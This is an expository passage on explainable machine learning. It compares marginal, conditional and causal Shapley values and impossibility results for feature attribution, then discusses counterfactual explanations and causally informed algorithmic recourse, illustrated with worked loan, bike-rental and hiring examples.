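In the bike example, the season affects the temperature. If someone could make it summer, the chance of a warm day would be 90%, so the causal scores are 0.3 for temperature and 0.2 for season, the same as the conditional ones. Now suppose a hotel's model uses only the season, so that x₁ is the season and x₂ the temperature, with the same frequencies as before. Warming the air doesn't make it summer, so v(2) is 0.5, and the causal scores are 0.5 for season and 0 for temperature, the same as the marginal ones. The two examples have the same function and the same table of frequencies, and differ only in that x₂ affects x₁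 in the first and x₁ affects x₂ in the second. If a hidden common cause accounted for the whole correlation, the scores would again be 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Heskes and colleagues tested their method on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C on both days and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores are almost the same for the two days and credit mainly temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. The causal scores divide the credit between season and temperature, and they differ between the two days.

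They argue that this is closer to how people explain things, because people compare what happened with what was normal. That is plausible, but they left user tests for later. The marginal scores may still describe the model's function correctly if the model responds to 13°C in much the same way in both months. But like partial dependence plots, these scores leave out indirect effects.

An earlier proposal by Frye and others, *asymmetric* Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the bike example, the only such order is season then temperature, which gives the season 0.4 and the temperature 0.1. These scores can depend heavily on the order the analyst assumes. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent fair inputs is 1. Whenever it returns 1, each input has an ordinary score of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input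 comes before the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, even if the first has no effect on the second.

### What a causal version must assume

An analyst rarely has a complete causal graph of the inputs, so Heskes and colleagues ask only for a partial causal order, such as season before weather. For inputs on the same level, the analyst must say whether they are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect one another. Setting one input doesn't change the others in the first case, but it does in the second. In the bike study, the researchers also assumed that the inputs jointly followed a bell-curve distribution. None of these assumptions affects the model's predictions, so accurate predictions can't confirm them.

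*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn the graph from data instead. It uses the PC algorithm, which searches for independences among the variables, and then estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. It therefore has the usual limits of discovery algorithms, such as relying on faithfulness.

Causal SHAP also multiplies each input's score by that input's share of the total estimated effects on the real outcome, then rescales the results so that they still add up to the right total. The resulting scores mix how the model uses an input with how that input affects the real outcome. Suppose a model simply adds two independent inputs, each of which is 1 above its average. Their ordinary Shapley values are 1 and 1. If the second input's effect on the real outcome is three times as large as the first's, Causal SHAP gives them 0.5 and 1.5, although the model weights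 them equally.

An input with no causal path to the outcome always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. The teacher's model of study time is an extreme case because its only input, the grade, has no effect on hours of study, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Ng and colleagues say their final scores keep a property of SHAP called consistency, which means an input's score can't fall if its contributions to the output stay the same or grow. Their proof covers the scores before rescaling, but the property can fail afterwards. For example, if the model's weight on the second input rises from 1 to 3, the first input contributes as much as before, but its score drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

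### Counterfactual explainability

Shapley values of this kind explain one prediction at a time. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, ask how much an input contributes to the variation in a model's predictions across all cases. Their idea comes from twin studies. To measure how much genes matter, we can imagine giving a person a twin with the same environment but newly drawn genes, and ask how much the two would differ.

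For a model, the analyst redraws the noise term behind one input, keeps the noise terms behind all the others, and lets the consequences pass through the causal graph. If Y is the original prediction and Y′ the new one, the input's *counterfactual explainability* is

ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 · Var(Y))

The value is 0 if redrawing the input never changes the prediction, and 1 if the new prediction is no more closely related to the original than a prediction for an unrelated case.

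Gao and Zhao show how much the result depends on the graph. Their model multiplies two statistically independent inputs, W₁ and W₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1.

| How the inputs arise | ξ of W₁ | ξ of W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ affects W₂ | 0 | 1 |
| W₂ affects W₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither affects the other | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, a coin flip determines whether W₂ copies W₁ or takes the opposite value. Changing W₁ therefore always changes W₂, and the product stays the same.

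The marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values are the same for these graphs. When both inputs are +1, all three give each input ½, because setting one input leaves the other equally likely to be +1 or −1. Counterfactual explainability also depends on whether W₂ would have been different in the same case, a question on the third level of Pearl's hierarchy.

The causal graph and the data therefore don't always determine the answer. Gao and Zhao assume that the noise terms behind the inputs are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. They also assume *comonotonicity*, which means roughly that the values an input would take under different settings of its causes are as closely aligned as possible. In the bike example, summer raises the chance of a warm day from 10% to 90%. Under comonotonicity, any day that would be warm in winter would also be warm in summer, so the season determines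 whether it is warm on 80% of days, and the season's explainability is 0.8. Without that assumption, the explainability could be anything from 0.8 to 1.

Gao and Zhao think people who disagree about the causal graph should get different explanations. For instance, if two videos always have identical content, the original should get the credit for their predicted revenue. *Technical Report* (2026) applies the measure to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and likewise presents the resulting scores as valid under an assumed causal structure.

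### What Shapley values can't reveal about a model

Marginal scores can also mislead when a model has only one input, so that no correlation is involved. The score is then the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and consider a case where x = 1 under two models:

Model C: 2x

Model D: 2.5 − 2 · (x − 0.5)²

Both models return 2 for this case and 0 on average, so the input x scores 2 in each. But a small increase in x raises Model C's output and lowers Model D's at the same rate. The positive score doesn't show which way the output would move.

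Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline data. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Under mild conditions on the model, so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up a model's slopes along a line from a baseline case to the case in question.

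The theorem is about someone who wants to know how a model responds to small changes in one input, and has two possible answers in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". It has two conditions:

1. The input can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline data lie nearby but outside the range of changes in question.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in either way within that range and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

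Any rule for choosing between the two answers from the scores alone then satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The rule's specificity is its chance of being right when the first answer is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right when the second is true, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The scores don't guarantee better results than flipping a coin, for which specificity and sensitivity add up to exactly 1. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes the model elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

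This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. The scores might also work better on real models than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

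The proof covers only the marginal version of SHAP, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version. They recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs instead of using SHAP. For example, an analyst may want to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

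### Choosing a version by the question

Sarpong and Commey survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think much of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions.

Sarpong and Commey say that the marginal version answers "if I forced this input to its baseline value, how would the prediction change?", which suits debugging. The conditional version answers "given that I observe this value, how does the expected prediction change?", which suits questions about what an input tells us. So the season's two scores for the warm summer day are compatible: the model doesn't use the season, but knowing the season helps someone guess what the model will predict. Neither score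 shows how the prediction would change if the season itself changed, which is what the causal version is meant to show.

Their descriptions fit v better than they fit the Shapley values, which average over many such questions. For the approved applicant with a steady job and an address north of the river, replacing only the job input with a random draw lowers the output by 0.5 on average, from 1 to 0.5. The job's Shapley value is 0.375 because it also includes the smaller difference that the job makes when the address is unknown. An analyst who wants the 0.5 can get it by changing only the job input and running the model.

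## Advice on how to get a different decision from a model

Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs, but someone refused a loan may care more about what would have got it approved. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations routinely provide this information, in statements it calls *counterfactual explanations*. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it turned her down because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved her at £45,000. The explanation is meant to help her understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before she applies again. The third aim is the most problematic, because raising the income entered in a model is a different intervention from raising the applicant's actual income.

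### The smallest change to the inputs

Many changes to a file could reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let x be the applicant's inputs, f the trained model and y′ the output she wants. They search for the altered inputs x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and d measures how far the altered inputs are from the real ones. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It is similar to the search used to train a model, except that it adjusts the inputs and keeps the weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights to fit the data.

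The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

The suggested change can depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network predicted below-average grades for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When distance was the sum of the squared differences, the smallest change that produced an average prediction raised the grade average to 8.4, far outside the usual range, and the exam score to 20.6. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

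This kind of explanation doesn't require a causal graph. It describes what the model f would output if some inputs changed and the rest stayed constant, so anyone who can run the model can check it. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a claim about what someone believes. A man who trusts people because they are Capricorns would trust a particular Capricorn less if she had a different star sign, even though star signs don't make anyone trustworthy.

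They also give practical reasons for leaving causes out. Accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to the public. These explanations can also help people find mistakes in their files. If a clerk typed £30,000 instead of £45,000, correcting that entry leaves the others unchanged, which fits the explanation's assumption.

### Advice that asks for too much

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show what can happen when an applicant treats such an explanation as a plan. In their example, a lender approves a loan if

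salary + 5 · savings ≥ $225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so her total is $200,000. The decision changes if the salary input alone rises to $100,000 or the savings input alone rises to $30,000.

But people in this example save 30% of their salary, plus or minus an amount U that varies from person to person:

savings = 0.3 · salary + U

The applicant's U is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her savings rise to 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. She therefore needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to her total directly and 1.5 through her savings.

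The lower figure is only as accurate as the savings equation. If she would save just 10% of a raise, a salary of $85,000 would bring her total to $215,000 and the lender would turn her down again. She would need to earn about $91,700.

Advice based on the model alone can also be insufficient. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a better rice harvest and can choose where to plant. Suppose a model's predicted yield rises by one unit for every 100 metres of altitude and by one unit for every degree Celsius of temperature. Raising only the altitude input by 100 metres improves the prediction. But an actual field 100 metres higher would also be about 1°C cooler, so its predicted yield would be no better.

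Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the listed features generally produces the intended inputs only if those features don't affect any of the model's other inputs. In the loan example, savings don't affect salary, so the advice to save another $5,000 works as stated.

An alternative is to search for the easiest action that would change the decision, instead of the nearest set of inputs that would. For each possible action, the method uses Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals to calculate what the applicant's other features would be. It can also allow for features such as a credit score, which people can change only by changing something else.

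They tried this on German credit records. The model classed one applicant, a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, as a bad risk. The ordinary search recommended that he wait six years, while the causal search recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. They had assumed the causal graph and fitted its equations by linear regression, so the comparison shows how much easier the advice would be to follow if the graph were right.

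### Changing the decision without becoming able to repay

Advice can be based on a correct prediction of how a loan applicant's features will change and still not improve her ability to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. A causal graph of the model's inputs won't show this problem unless it also includes repayment.

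König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome it predicts. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops could hide a visitor's symptoms and get him in, but he would be just as likely to be infected. Vaccination would reduce his risk of infection. The method of Karimi and colleagues may recommend the cough drops, because it looks for the easiest action that changes the decision.

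The improvement-focused method instead looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y=1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

where Y=1 is the good outcome in the world, such as repaying the loan, and γ is the required chance of achieving it. This restricts its recommendations to causes of Y.

In one simulation, a model predicted programmers' skill from facts such as their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and the earlier causal method recommended only changes to their GitHub profiles, such as submitting more code updates, and almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience.

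Getting a degree takes far more effort than making a profile busier, so an applicant who just wants an interview might prefer to be advised to work on her profile. König and colleagues reply that an employer who promises to honour such advice commits itself to wrong decisions. Without a promise, the employer may have replaced its model by the time she reapplies. In their simulations, other models trained on the same data often rejected people who had gamed the first model, but accepted people who had improved nearly as often as the first model had. König and colleagues concede that gaming may be justified if the model does something morally questionable.

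Improvement doesn't guarantee acceptance, but it can make acceptance likely. Suppose the average score of people who take the recommended action equals γ, their chance of a good outcome. Let t be the score needed for acceptance and η the share who reach it. Nobody scores above 1 and those who miss the threshold score at most t, so

γ ≤ η · 1 + (1 − η) · t

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

If γ is 95% and t is 50%, the model accepts at least 90% of them.

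### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when an employer retrains its model on data that include people who followed earlier recommendations. If many applicants use software to generate GitHub activity, activity is no longer a sign of skill, so the new model gives it less weight or none, and those applicants have wasted their effort.

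The tests used simulated data and a causal model fitted to college records, where the aim was to predict first-year grades. In the college test, the acceptance rate among people who had changed an effect of the outcome fell by nearly 80% after retraining. Among people who had changed a cause, it did not fall in any of the tests.

However, König and colleagues show that advice to change a cause can fail too. In their example, half of applicants have a degree. Qualification depends on having a degree and on an unrecorded trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among applicants without one, only those who are qualified are active.

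A model with a 50% threshold accepts everyone with a degree, because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. Suppose the employer advises these rejected applicants to get a degree. They all have autonomy of 0.55 or less, and getting a degree would make only those above 0.45 qualified, which is 0.10/0.55 = 18% of them. If people who followed this advice make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share of degree-holders falls to 43%. The retrained model then rejects every degree-holder, including those the original model accepted.

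The degree helps, since it raises the qualified share of the whole population from 45% to 55%. But the first rejection was evidence of low autonomy, and the applicant's new file no longer contains that evidence. An adviser who knew only the population figures would greatly overestimate her chances.

Avasarala and colleagues propose that the lender anticipate these reactions. Their method predicts how applicants will respond to a scoring rule, refits the rule to the predicted responses, and repeats this until the rule stops changing. On partly simulated loan data, the fully refitted rule settled quickly when applicants responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly. Smaller adjustments made steadier progress. The method requires the lender to already have a causal model of how each action affects both the applicant's features and her ability to repay.

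### Does a changed case explain the decision?

Suppose a bank's model rejects Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have accepted him at $35,000. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) argues that this explains very little about why the model rejected him. His salary might have no effect until it reaches $35,000, or the model might accept him at $34,000 if he also enrolled in an MBA programme. The paper adds that physicists wouldn't settle for a list of such cases without looking for the equation behind them.

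White and d'Avila Garcez start from Woodward's view that an explanation answers questions about what would have been different. They conclude that a satisfactory explanation needs both a causal equation relating the inputs to the output and changed cases that the equation supports. This equation describes how the model's output would change, not what would happen in Mr Jones's life. Their method, CLEAR, finds the equation by running the model on many altered versions of a case and fitting a regression to the results. In one example, changing a person's status to "married" moved a neural network's output to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports this difference so that users can see how closely the equation matches the model.

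In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2023) treats causal understanding as a matter of degree. On his account, someone partly understands an output if she correctly identifies at least one of its causes, and fully understands it if she identifies them all without including anything false. He argues that counterfactual explanations can provide causal understanding of a model but don't reliably provide full understanding, and suggests combining them with Pearl's and Woodward's methods for identifying causes.

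Baron's distinction fits the applicant with $25,000 in savings. If she learns that $30,000 would have been enough, she knows one thing that the decision depended on. She might wrongly conclude that her salary didn't matter. The lender's formula would correct this, because it shows that any combination works if

extra salary + 5 · extra savings ≥ $25,000

White and d'Avila Garcez themselves call changed cases shallow causal explanations at best, which is close to what Baron means by partial understanding. They also accept that a bank customer may need only a chart of the most important inputs and a few changed cases. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much someone has to know before we call that knowledge an explanation.

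Even with the full formula, the applicant can't tell that a $10,000 raise would be enough. She also needs the equation for her savings, which describes her and not the model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) likewise separates the question of why a model made a decision from the question of how to get a different one. An explanation alone doesn't identify an action to recommend, although finding such an action does produce an explanation, because it involves working out which inputs the action would change and what the model would then return.

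### Contesting a decision

An applicant who thinks a decision was wrong often doesn't need to know what would happen if she changed her circumstances. In the law school example, the smallest changes that gave the two Black students an average prediction included changing their race to white, while for the three white students only the exam score changed. This shows, without a causal graph of students, that the network's predictions for the Black students depended on their race.

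The best explanation for contesting a decision may be useless as advice. In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues imagine someone who can't enter an event because a model predicts a high Covid risk, partly based on his country of origin. Advice to get vaccinated might get him in next time, but it would hide his grounds for complaint. Knowing that the model would have predicted a lower risk if he came from another country would help him more in contesting the decision, although he can't act on it to get in.

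Contesting a decision requires only facts about the model when the complaint is that a file contains an error or that the model used something it was not allowed to use. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each explanation describes only some of the inputs that matter. If using country of origin is lawful when there is a good reason for it, the visitor may also have to show that it has no real bearing on infection, which changing the model's inputs can't establish.

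### Searching when the graph is uncertain

Several recent methods for generating advice add causal constraints to the search for a changed case, and differ mainly in where they get the causal graph. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) learns the graph from data and penalises cases in which a feature doesn't match the values of its direct causes. With the right graph, this penalty would apply to a case with a large raise but unchanged savings.

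The discovery algorithm assumes linear effects, noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, and no causal loops. The paper warns that these assumptions may fail and that the results are plausible only according to the learned graph. If the graph is missing an arrow, impossible cases can be accepted as plausible, and a false arrow can rule out possible ones.

Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, build the graph into the classifier, so the search respects the dependencies among features without extra constraints. They say the arrows represent dependencies and "potential causal relations". But a graph can reproduce every dependency and still be a poor guide to action, like the network in which wet pavement leads to rain. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*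 (2026) leaves causal methods out of its analysis and notes that the causal model is often unknown in practice.

Another approach is to look for advice that works under every causal graph that fits the data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a mortgage applicant. The data can't show whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. Suppose that approval requires her savings minus her debt to rise by $10,000. If every extra dollar she saves also cuts her debt by a dollar, saving $5,000 more is enough. If every dollar of debt she repays also adds a dollar to her savings, repaying $5,000 is enough. Under the other graph, each plan achieves only $5,000 of the required rise. Doing both works under either graph, but takes twice the effort.

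Sometimes no action works under every graph, so Li and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement. In a simulation with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, they looked for advice for 1,000 people:

| Advice must work under | People who received advice | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| At least 16 graphs | 436 | 184 |

Under the weaker requirement, more people received advice but it helped fewer of them, because the true graph could be one of those under which the advice failed. All 436 recommendations passed a second check against the fitted models, so the check did not reveal that most would fail. Some advice failed even under the strict requirement, partly because the researchers had to estimate each graph's equations from only 128 cases.

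Whether a method finds advice also depends on what applicants can change. In a partly simulated loan test with eight candidate graphs, the strict method found advice for 92% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, but for 2% when they could not.

Li and colleagues assume that the true causal graph is among the candidates and that there are no hidden common causes. They also count advice as successful if it reverses the model's decision. Advice that reverses the decision under every candidate graph could therefore still be to open dummy credit card accounts, unless the search also requires that the advice make the applicant more likely to repay.
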